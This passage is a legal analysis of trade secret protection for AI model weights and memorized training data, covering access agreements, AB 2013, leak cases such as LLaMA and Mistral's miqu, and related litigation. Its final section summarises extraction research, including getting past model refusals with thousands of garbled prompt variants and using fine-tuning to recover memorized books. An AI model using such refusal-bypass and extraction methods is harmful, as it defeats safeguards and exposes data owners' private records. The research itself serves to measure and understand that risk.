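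A confidentiality clause would help, but probably not enough if anyone can get the weights by typing a name and ticking a box. The developer could not show that it knew who held its secret, and competitors could easily sign up. A court would be more sympathetic if the developer checked each applicant's identity and purpose, refused some, and kept track of the copies.

Signed access for a limited group should preserve secrecy, because every recipient then has a duty to keep the weights secret. The group need not be very small, since the drawings in *Rockwell* and in the 1971 Delaware case had gone to many outsiders. The federal district court in Delaware later allowed a claim over the customer-facing parts of an online platform, ChathamDirect, to proceed. Its owner alleged that two defendants had used their access to develop a competing product. The judge had to assume the allegations were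 true, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss.

Developers sometimes widen access in stages, which a US commerce agency discussed in 2024 as a possible legal requirement. The weights stay secret through the early stages if every recipient signs a confidentiality agreement, even if the developer has announced that it will publish them later. They stop being secret once people who have not promised confidentiality get access. Someone who steals the weights a month before a planned release has therefore still stolen a trade secret, though the developer may have trouble proving much loss.

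### Weights on customers' devices

A developer may also ship its weights inside phones, cars or hospital equipment. Buyers usually agree only to standard terms, so the developer has to argue that they can use the weights without being able to see them.

Older software cases support this argument. In *Data General v. Grumman* (1994), the First Circuit upheld a computer maker's trade secret claim over diagnostic software distributed only in machine-readable form. Users could run the program without learning how it was written. Hrdy notes in Written Description that courts defer heavily to measures that keep information secret in practice, including compiling code so that it is hard to understand.

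The analogy fails if a buyer can copy the weights. Compiling a program hides the source code that a competitor would need to understand and change the program easily. Weights have no source code behind them, so the numbers on the device are the secret, already in the form a competitor would want. If they sit in an ordinary unencrypted file, a court that followed *Arkeyo* would probably conclude that the developer had disclosed them to every buyer. Scrambling the numbers adds little protection if the device also contains the software that unscrambles them, because a competitor can copy both.

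The developer's position is much better if the device stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip. As with queries, whether the weights stay secret then depends on how hard they are to extract. They would lose their secrecy if a free tool could extract them in an afternoon, but not if the work took specialists many months.

The developer may not be able to sue such specialists, at least if they bought the device honestly. Some software precedents suggest that breaking a ban on reverse engineering can be misappropriation as well as breach of contract, which would extend liability to people who never accepted the terms. Hrdy argues that federal law rules this out. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law's summary of her view, the DTSA makes reverse engineering lawful, and a state cannot treat it as trade secret theft just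 because a company's standard terms forbid it. A contractual ban carries more weight in the EU, for the reasons given earlier.

In the United States, the obvious alternative is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley expect it to offer developers limited help because weights are probably not copyrightable. A single buyer who broke the lock could publish the file for everyone, so a cautious developer would put a model on devices only if it could accept the weights becoming public.

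### Giving weights to a regulator

Giving weights to a government agency does not necessarily end their secrecy. The agency is not a competitor, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The larger risk is that the agency may later have legal authority to disclose the weights. In *Monsanto*, the company's right to compensation depended on the legal protections in force when it submitted each set of data.

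| When Monsanto submitted the data | The law at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? | Nearest case for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise to keep health and safety data secret | No | Giving weights to an agency informally |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, and the EPA could not disclose them | Yes, if Monsanto had marked the data and received too little compensation | Giving weights under a statute that guarantees secrecy |
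| After September 30, 1978 | The statute warned that the EPA could disclose much of the data | No | Applying for a licence under rules that allow disclosure |

The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality to companies that submitted data. Before giving its weights to an agency, a developer should therefore get an express promise of secrecy, mark the weights as trade secrets, and check which laws allow the agency to publish information it holds. If possible, the developer should let the agency test the model on the developer's own computers. Private evaluators need to sign agreements like those discussed earlier.

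### What a release leaves secret

Publishing a set of weights reveals most of the model's architecture, but the training data and operational metadata (which describes how the system performs) can remain trade secrets. *Unbundling AI Openness* treats these four as separate components, each of which a developer can open or withhold.

- **The training method.** Here the machine-readable software cases fit well, because nobody can decompile weights into the data mixture, the filtering rules and the failed experiments behind them. But developers often publish a technical report alongside an open model, and whatever it describes is no longer secret.
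- **The training data.** Private records stay secret to the extent that nobody can recover them from the published weights, which a later section examines.
- **Unreleased checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. An earlier or later one contains different numbers, and the published version does not let anyone calculate them. A developer that publishes several lightly modified versions of the same unreleased checkpoint takes more risk, because comparing them may reveal much of what they have in common.
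- **Larger models in the same family.** By the reasoning in *Rockwell*, publishing a small model does not disclose the large one, even if the developer trained the small model on the large one's answers.

A developer can undermine these claims by describing the release vaguely. If it announces that a model is "fully open" and later sues over the training method, the defendant will quote the announcement. Stating exactly which components the release includes is safer.

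### Laws that require publication

So far the developer has chosen what to release. California's AB 2013, a training data transparency law enacted in September 2024, limits that choice. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, but does not require anyone to publish weights.

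The statute lists twelve topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contains personal information. The statute has no general exemption for open-weight models. It sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law.

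xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is unconstitutionally vague. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. His order did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

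xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision, and the duty to post summaries remained in force. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

The trade secret argument depends on whether the law requires developers to disclose any trade secrets. Goodwin (2026) points out that nobody has explained how much detail a "high-level" summary needs. The summaries companies have posted suggest that it needs little. OpenAI's lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and xAI's is similarly general. A competitor would learn almost nothing from them. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That objection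 would be serious if California required developers to name particular datasets, and it would be strongest for a developer that had found an unusual source.

*Monsanto* helps California argue that it owes no compensation. A developer that released a model after September 2024 knew what the state would require, as Monsanto did after 1978. Models released in 2022 and 2023 are a harder case because their developers had no such warning. But nobody had promised those developers secrecy either, and the Court gave Monsanto no compensation for data it had submitted before 1972 without such a promise. The comparison is imperfect, since Monsanto gave its data to an agency to get a registration, whereas AB 2013 makes companies publish information they had never shared with the state.

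xAI's First Amendment claim does not depend on secrecy, so it could win the appeal even if its summary contained no trade secrets. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. Whatever the court decides, a developer cannot regain the secrecy of details it has already posted. Until then it should answer every topic without giving more detail than the law requires.

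### Model B, and Model C before the leak

The weights of Model B are not a trade secret, even if the licence forbids commercial use or the company now deletes the file from its website. A user who breaks the licence may be liable for breach of contract, but a competitor who gets a copy from somebody else has probably done nothing unlawful. The company keeps its claims to the training method, the weights of Model A and any checkpoints of Model B that it has not released.

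If Model B is available in California, the company must also post a summary under AB 2013. It would have to disclose roughly how many records it used, whether it bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information, and who their sources or owners are. It would not have to publish the clinical notes themselves, but if they came from one hospital that no competitor has thought to approach, the hospital's name may be worth protecting. The company would want legal advice on whether a general description such as "licensed clinical records" is enough.

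Model C was almost certainly still a trade secret the day before it leaked, because all 40 research groups had promised to keep it secret. The company's failure to check that they had deleted their copies does not amount to publication.

A defendant would look for a gap in the agreements. If only the head of each group had signed, students and visiting researchers with access to the file might have had no duty to keep it secret. If the promise of secrecy ended with the project, groups that had finished their work might have been free to share the weights even before the leak. The company should be able to produce all 40 agreements and show who had access under each, because to make a claim against whoever leaked or copied the file, it must first prove that the weights were secret when the leak happened.

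## Judging leaks and theft of weights

Someone who steals model weights is usually liable if the developer can prove who did it. It is much harder to judge whether the weights remain a trade secret against everyone else. Courts assess a thief's conduct as of the theft, so an engineer who copied the file on Monday does not escape liability just because strangers were downloading it by Friday. But a competitor who downloads it on Friday may be free to use it if the weights were no longer a trade secret by then. The competitor often matters more to the developer, because leakers tend to be anonymous or unable to pay for the damage.

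As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether leaked weights are still secret. The nearest precedents concern Scientology texts, a car maker's internal papers, DVD encryption and Windows source code.

### Secrets posted on the internet

The Religious Technology Center, which holds the rights to Scientology's advanced training materials, sued several former members who put them online, including Dennis Erlich, who had posted to an internet discussion group about Scientology. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995), Ronald Whyte, a federal judge in California, was troubled that an anonymous user could destroy valuable rights this way. But he thought that anyone who wanted to compete with the church would probably read that group, so the texts had become known to potential competitors. Erlich could not rely on his own improper postings to show that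 the secret was gone, but he could rely on postings by strangers.

Two months later, in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in Virginia. Arnaldo Lerma posted the documents on July 31 and August 1. The Center, which regularly searched the internet for its texts, warned him on August 11. He refused to cooperate, and it got a restraining order the same day. US Marshals also received a warrant to seize his computer. The Washington Post obtained a copy from a California court, where the documents had been in a public file for 28 months. Church members had been signing the file out and holding it all day to keep others from reading it.

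Brinkema ruled for the Post. The open court file would have been enough, but she put more weight on the ten days online. She considered a secret posted on the internet "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve". She added that the person who first posts a secret may be liable, but someone who merely downloads it is not.

A developer that asks a court to stop people from reposting its weights should also expect a free speech defence. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a student had used his website to publish internal Ford documents that he knew were confidential. Judge Nancy Edmunds, in Michigan, thought he had probably broken the state's trade secret law, but she refused to ban publication because the First Amendment almost never allows a court to prohibit speech in advance. But in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), which concerned secret computer code that weights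 resemble more than they resemble Ford's documents, the Supreme Court of California held that an injunction against posting the code was constitutional if trade secret law justified it, partly because the technical details added little to public debate.

The code in *Bunner* was DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling film studios used to prevent copying of DVDs. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed the scrambling system only to companies that promised to keep it secret. DeCSS appeared online on October 6, 1999, apparently because a Norwegian programmer had reverse engineered a licensee's software. The film industry's lawyers learned of it on October 25 and sent 66 demand letters in November, beginning on November 4. About 25 sites took the program down. By the time the Association sued on December 27, it had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 countries that showed or linked to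 DeCSS. Protesters then handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

In *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial judge's order banning the defendants from posting the program DeCSS. The judge had feared that if posting a secret online ended its protection, thieves would post secrets as quickly and widely as they could. The appeals court agreed that posting does not automatically end secrecy, which can survive if the publication is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that competitors don't generally learn of it. But DeCSS had reached a worldwide audience that was waiting for it.

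The court reasoned that Andrew Bunner disclosed no secret if the program was already public when he posted it, and that the injunction came too late to prevent any harm if the program became public between his posting and the order. The Association had no evidence of when Bunner posted, and it had dropped its case against him a month before the ruling, according to Bloomberg News' *Court Says Net-Spread DVD Code Isn't Trade Secret* (2004). The court also rejected the argument that Bunner was liable because he knew where the program came from. After heavy press coverage, nearly everyone knows its origin, so the argument would make the public liable for repeating common knowledge.

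Parts of the source code for two versions of Windows leaked in February 2004, and William Genovese offered them for sale on his website. An investigator and an undercover agent each paid him $20. Genovese argued that he had found the code online and could not have known that it was still a trade secret. In *United States v. Genovese* (2005), Judge William Pauley, in New York, let the prosecution go ahead. He reasoned that a secret can survive an illicit release if the relevant public does not generally know it, and Genovese's advertisement had described the code as "jacked" and hard to find. Genovese pleaded guilty and received two years in prison.

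### How courts tell whether the secret survived

Rowe (2007), who applied her test to *Lerma* and *Bunner*, proposes that a court first confirm that the information was secret before the leak, then consider how quickly the owner acted, how far the information spread, and whether the recipient had reason to know it was a trade secret. The cases suggest that the spread matters most. The Center acted within eleven days and still lost, so speed helps only if it keeps the information from competitors. Who downloads the weights matters too, because a hundred downloads by rival laboratories do more harm than ten thousand by people who could not run the model.

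The wording of the federal statute gives developers an argument against *Lerma*. Information loses protection if others could readily ascertain it "through proper means", and knowingly downloading a stolen file is hardly proper. But the statute also denies protection to information that is "generally known", and it doesn't mention how people came to know it. A stolen file on a few obscure sites could therefore remain a trade secret even if it is easy to download, but not once thousands of engineers are using it.

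The developer would probably have to prove that competitors could not have discovered its weights lawfully. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial in July 2026 because the first judge had wrongly made the defendant prove that competitors could have discovered the secrets lawfully. A developer needs records of downloads and copies from the first hours of a leak, since it may not be able to reconstruct them a year later.

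### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced its LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. On March 3, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta could not get the weights back by going to a single site. Within about ten days, a volunteer had written software that ran the model on a laptop, and the Stanford researchers had built Alpaca from the model.

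Meta told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that it still believed in its release strategy. It sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies, but is not publicly known to have sued anyone over the leak. Under the reasoning in *Bunner*, the LLaMA weights stopped being secret within days, because software developers around the world were eager to have them. A court would first have asked whether Meta's research terms required secrecy or only non-commercial use. The issue lost most of its importance in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

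The French company Mistral had a smaller leak. On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu on Hugging Face, and on January 31 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was Mistral's. He wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file contained a watermark and rounded weights (rounding is a common way to shrink a model). Mistral did not insist on removal, and Mensch jokingly suggested that the poster might add an attribution.

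Mensch also called the leaked model an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". That phrase would have badly damaged a trade secret claim, because the defendant would have quoted it as evidence that Mistral had not kept the model secret even before the leak. Rounding the weights would not have helped the claim much, because although the exact originals stayed private, the rounded model worked nearly as well for a competitor. The watermark was more useful, since it could help Mistral identify which customer's copy had leaked.

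| Leak | First posting | Owner's response | Spread | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientology texts | July 31, 1995 | Warning and restraining order after 11 days | Open to all internet users, and already in a court file | Lost |
| DeCSS | October 6, 1999 | Letters after 29 days, lawsuit after 82 | At least 118 web pages in 11 countries | Not shown to have survived |
| LLaMA | March 3, 2023 | Copyright notices | BitTorrent, laptop software and derived models within about ten days | Almost certainly lost, but no court ruled |
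| Mistral's miqu | January 28, 2024 | Public confirmation after 3 days | Public download page | Almost certainly lost, but no court ruled |

A company is much more likely to keep its trade secrets if it catches a theft before anything reaches the public. According to xAI, its engineer Xuechen Li took source code and other confidential material in the summer of 2025, around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI sued him that August and obtained a court order barring him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its information. OpenAI withdrew the offer. xAI does not appear to have alleged publication, so the material probably remained secret.

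### Whom the owner can sue

Under section 1839(5) of the federal statute, a person may not acquire a secret if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using a secret without consent is unlawful if the person used improper means to get it, owed a duty of secrecy, or knew or should have known at the time that it came from someone who had done wrong. In every case, the information must still be secret when the person acts.

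| Person | Position while the weights are still secret | Owner's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insider who takes the file | Liable for acquiring it, and again for disclosing it | Proving who it was |
| First person to post it | Liable if they knew or should have known that the file was stolen | Anonymity |
| Downloader who knows its origin | Liable for acquiring it | Proving what the downloader knew, and that the download came early enough |
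| Hosting site | Probably immune from a federal claim | Section 230, explained below |
| User who learns the truth later | Liable for use after learning it | Showing when the user found out |

Brinkema's remark that a downloader cannot be liable is hard to reconcile with this wording. She decided the case under Virginia law, 21 years before Congress passed the DTSA. The case also concerned a newspaper that had asked a court clerk for a public document, which is quite different from an engineer at a rival laboratory downloading a file labelled as leaked weights. The rest of her reasoning is still useful to such an engineer if the weights had already spread widely.

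Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, except claims under intellectual property law. Congress provided that the DTSA does not count as intellectual property law for that purpose, so a hosting site is probably safe from a federal trade secret claim even after a warning. Many sites remove stolen files anyway. Developers often send copyright notices because sites have a routine for handling them. This is risky for weights, which may not be copyrightable, because a knowingly false notice can create liability. A notice that covers the developer's code and documentation is safer.

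A company that installs the weights in good faith is not liable for what it did before it learned where they came from. Continued use becomes unlawful once the developer writes to explain, but only if the letter arrives while the weights are still secret. The DTSA lets a judge allow further use in return for a royalty if stopping immediately would be unfair, perhaps because the company has built a product around the model. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has a similar rule for innocent users.

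Recipients abroad are harder to reach. The DTSA covers conduct outside the United States if the offender is American or if an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the country. A foreign laboratory that downloads leaked weights from an American server might be covered, though enforcing a judgment could still be difficult. In Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, Tishler, a trade secret litigator, said of distillation in China that it would be "very challenging to address it through a U.S. court". Her point also applies to leaked weights.

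### Suing a rival that hires the engineer

A developer whose engineer leaves with the weights needs more than suspicion to sustain a claim against the new employer, as xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that two of the eight employees who changed jobs had allegedly taken xAI material while talking to the same OpenAI recruiter over the encrypted app Signal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the claim in February 2026 because xAI described the employees' conduct but not OpenAI's. The order against Li also weakened xAI's claim. He never started at OpenAI, so xAI could not plausibly allege that OpenAI had used anything he took.

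xAI tried again with a narrower theory, that Li had revealed its training methods in a presentation during his job interviews. Lin dismissed this version for good in *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc* on June 15, 2026. Besides treating such presentations as routine, she found too little in the complaint to show that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. The first slide carried the words "confidential material", but xAI did not allege that Li had shown it. OpenAI's engineers could also have taken the label to refer to Li's promise to keep the recruitment confidential. Nor did the complaint make clear how detailed the slides were.

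Lin also held that OpenAI would not have acquired the secrets just by listening, because acquisition under the DTSA requires active conduct and xAI alleged only passive receipt. This would have mattered less if Li had handed over a weights file, because copying the file onto the company's own computers is active conduct. An employer that then runs the model or trains from it has also used the secret. The ruling would help an employer whose new engineer kept the file on a personal laptop without telling anyone.

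As a contrast, Lin cited a biotechnology case in which the documents bore the owner's name, were marked confidential on the cover and came with an instruction not to show them to others. A developer can easily do the same by writing its name and a confidentiality notice into the weights file. A thief could delete the notice, but a rival that received the file with the notice intact would struggle to claim it didn't know the weights were confidential.

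Apple's July 2026 complaint against OpenAI contains the sort of allegations that xAI's lacked. According to Beck Reed Riden's summary, Apple alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop and exploited a bug to download dozens of files while working for OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive who had come from Apple asked candidates to bring actual parts to their interviews. These are only allegations, and they concern hardware, but they describe active acquisition and a reason to know, the elements Lin found missing from xAI's complaint.

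xAI has taken its case to the Ninth Circuit, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on July 13, and no ruling had been reported by early December. The appeal could change the rule on passive receipt. In the meantime, OpenAI has asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees on the ground that xAI sued in bad faith. A developer should therefore investigate before suing, though it must also move fast if the weights are about to spread. It can resolve the conflict by suing the engineer at once and the employer later, as xAI did, but with a longer investigation in between.

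If the case had continued, xAI would have needed to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that proving use will be among the hardest issues in such lawsuits. An outsider can rarely tell whether a stolen training method improved a model. Use of stolen weights should be easier to prove, because separately trained models have unrelated weights, and an expert can compare the two files if a court orders the rival to produce its own. Some further training would change the weights without hiding the resemblance. But the comparison would not reveal the theft if the rival had used the stolen model only to generate training data for a new one.

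### Criminal prosecution

The leading criminal case about AI secrets concerned supercomputer technology, not weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's specialised AI chips and graphics processor systems, the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Ding was meanwhile founding a company in China, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

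In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts, although he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

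Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

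The same theft statute would cover an engineer who sold weights to a competitor. It less certainly covers someone who posts them for free out of principle, because prosecutors must prove that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. They could argue that anyone who gives away an expensive model knows that competitors will profit from it. A prosecution will not restore secrecy in either case, and Ding's restitution suggests that it may not compensate the developer for much.

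### What a court can still order

**Injunctions.** A judge can order a thief to stop using the weights, delete them and say who else received them. The DTSA does not allow an order that prevents someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows, so a developer needs evidence of threatened misuse. Once the weights are public, a ban on disclosing them achieves nothing. A ban on using them may still help, because it can last long enough to remove the thief's head start over competitors who waited until the weights were public. Article 13 of the EU Directive lets a defendant have an order lifted when the information stops being a trade secret, unless the defendant was responsible.

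**Seizure.** In extraordinary circumstances, the DTSA lets a judge order marshals to seize property without first hearing the other side. The developer must show, among other things, that an ordinary order would not work because the person would evade it, and that the person has the secret and would hide or destroy it if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days. Seizure is useful when the secret is on a departing engineer's laptop, but it does little once strangers have copies. The marshals' warrant for Lerma's computer, for example, did not save the Center's secrets.

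**Damages.** The developer can recover its losses and any additional profit the defendant made, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, a court can add up to twice that amount. Lost lead time is usually the central issue. Suppose stolen weights let a rival launch a product a year early, at a profit of $2 million a month, so that the head start is worth about $24 million. If an unconnected person published the same weights one month after the theft, the rival could argue that it would have had them lawfully from then on, which would reduce the figure to $2 million. A thief who published the weights should not be able to use that argument, on the same principle that Whyte applied to Erlich.

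The developer may prefer to claim what the rival saved by not training its own model. Courts disagree about whether to award these savings. In *Syntel Sterling v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit refused to do so under the DTSA, partly because the owner's secrets had kept their value. A developer whose weights have spread across the internet can argue that its case is different because its secrets have lost their value.

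### A timeline for Model C

Suppose an anonymous user posts Model C's weights on a file-sharing site on Monday, March 2, 2026. The figures in the table are invented, but the pace resembles that of the LLaMA leak.

| Date | What has happened | Are the weights still secret? | What the company should have done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | A handful of people download the file | Almost certainly | Set up automatic searches for its files, and prepared a removal request |
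| March 4 | The company finds the post, which has 60 downloads | Probably | Confirmed that the file is Model C, saved the page and its download count, and asked the site to remove the file |
| March 6 | A technology news site reports the leak, and copies appear on three other sites | Doubtful | Sued the unknown poster, asked the court for a restraining order and the site's account records, and written to all 40 research groups and to any rival known to have the file |
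| March 13 | Thousands have the file, and some run it on laptops | Probably not | Turned its attention from removing copies to identifying early recipients |
| March 31 | Anyone can find a copy with a web search | No | Gathered evidence of lost sales and of each early recipient's head start |
| March 4, 2029 | Three years have passed since the company found the post | No | Filed any remaining federal claims |

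The company has the best chance of saving the secret between March 2 and March 6. If the site removes the file on March 4 and can show that 60 people downloaded it, the company has a fair argument that the release was transient, and it can ask the court to order the downloaders it can identify to delete their copies. If even one of the 60 passes the file to a popular BitTorrent site, the argument soon fails.

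A rival that knowingly downloaded the weights on March 3 is liable even though they later became public, but the company may recover damages only for the rival's short head start. A hospital that downloads them in April is probably free to use them. The research group broke its agreement by leaking the file, and that contract claim does not depend on whether the weights are still secret.

All 40 copies are identical, so the company has to identify that group by other means. It could ask each group to certify where its copies are and who had access to them, then compare the answers with the site's account records.

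## Deciding what happens to training data held in the weights

Anyone who gets a weights file also gets the training data the model memorized, but this does not automatically make the data public. A private record probably stays a trade secret as long as competitors don't know it and could not extract it from the model without considerable time or expense. It loses protection once somebody posts it where competitors will find it, or once it could be obtained with little time or expense, even if nobody has done so yet. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied these rules to data inside a model. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*, published in April, identified no reported decision on whether information is readily ascertainable when AI queries can reveal it.

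The data may belong to the developer or to somebody else. The example developer chose to train on its own clinical notes, so a court would ask whether it was careful enough in doing so. But a model can also contain other people's secrets, such as a manufacturing process that an engineer pasted into a chatbot or a leaked document that a web crawler collected. The developer cannot claim those secrets as its own, and their owners may not know they are there.

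It matters how exposed a record is. Some records leave a trace in the weights that no known method can turn back into text. Others can be extracted by someone who spends enough time or money on prompts. A few have already been extracted and posted on a website. Researchers have mostly studied how much text they can extract, usually with famous books.

### Books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models through their ordinary APIs (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue the text verbatim. If the answer was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many garbled versions of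 the request, with shuffled words or digits in place of letters, until one worked. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 versions with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book almost word for word, Gemini 76.8% and Grok 70.3%. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%, then refused to continue after the first chapter. These were the best results. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They chose mainly books that another model was already known to have memorized heavily. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. Ahmed and colleagues warned all four providers in September, and found 90 days later that the method still worked on some systems.

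Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, extracted text from books held in models without supplying any of that text. They fine-tuned three models, giving each some further training on a small set of examples, to expand plot summaries into full passages, much as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning, collected 100 answers for each, and measured the share of each book's words that appeared in runs of at least five words matching the answers. The test covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors.

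Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of a book on average and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Fine-tuning on real books probably reactivated text that the models had memorized in their original training.

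The 85–90% figure overstates how much usable text came out. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was about 49%, and 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more, which are more likely to reveal a secret, made up about 6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book. But the results varied widely, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of that length.

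Liu and colleagues also tested the raw and instruction-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The raw version readily reproduced the books. The instruction-trained version hardly reproduced them at all, but fine-tuning it brought most of the text back. A developer that tests only its finished model could therefore conclude that it leaks nothing, even though anyone who can fine-tune it could recover memorized text.

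*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk for each passage as the probability that a model, given the words just before the passage, will produce it. An early Llama model produced one passage of *The Great Gatsby* word for word about one time in seven, and at least 36% of the time if near matches count. The paper treats a passage as extractable if the probability is at least 1 in 1,000. By that standard, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable word for word from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 2.57% were extractable if near matches count. The risk varied with the size of the model and the type of text.

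These probabilities help estimate the effort needed to extract information, which matters for whether it is readily ascertainable. Someone needs about ln 20 ÷ *p* attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage at least once, where *p* is the probability of getting it in one attempt. That is about 300 attempts if *p* is 1 in 100, and 3,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. A program can send 3,000 prompts quickly, so the harder part is usually knowing what to put in them.

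### Smaller and more valuable datasets

Competitors would probably rather have the data that developers use late in training to teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) recovered some of this data from models whose makers had published it, which let the researchers check the results. They prompted the models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The models then generated a question and an answer, which together were often almost the same as a real training example.

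Ordinary text matching missed most of these cases. In one, OLMo 2 reproduced a maths problem and its worked solution but changed four of the five answer options. By comparing meaning instead of wording, Barbero and colleagues estimated that text matching undercounts memorization at least tenfold. They also trained another model on recovered data, and it achieved a meaningful part of the original's performance. Their method requires control over the marker, which closed models do not normally allow.

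A clinical note extracted with the wrong diagnosis and dose no longer describes the patient, but a competitor could still train on it, just as a maths problem with different numbers is still a good training example. Extraction could therefore copy much of a collection's value as training data without accurately revealing a single note.

Other methods find public substitutes for the training data without recovering any of its records. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched public text for examples that would push the weights in the same direction. In sorting news articles by topic, a model trained on 1,000 of these examples was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for random examples and 88% for the real data. On a harder task with 14 categories, the scores were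 60%, 40% and 88%. The largest model tested had about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated the proportions of different kinds of data in a fine-tuning set. On BERT, an older language model, their best estimates of each category's share were off by an average of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 15.4 points if they had assumed equal shares. Their best average error for GPT-2 was 10.4 points. They could draw sample records from the same sources as the training data, which an outsider usually can't do with private notes.

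The table compares what these methods would mean for the example developer's notes, if they worked as well on them.

| Work | What an outsider would need | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | API access and the opening words of a note | The text of individual notes |
| Liu and colleagues | Permission to fine-tune, and a description of each passage | The text of individual notes |
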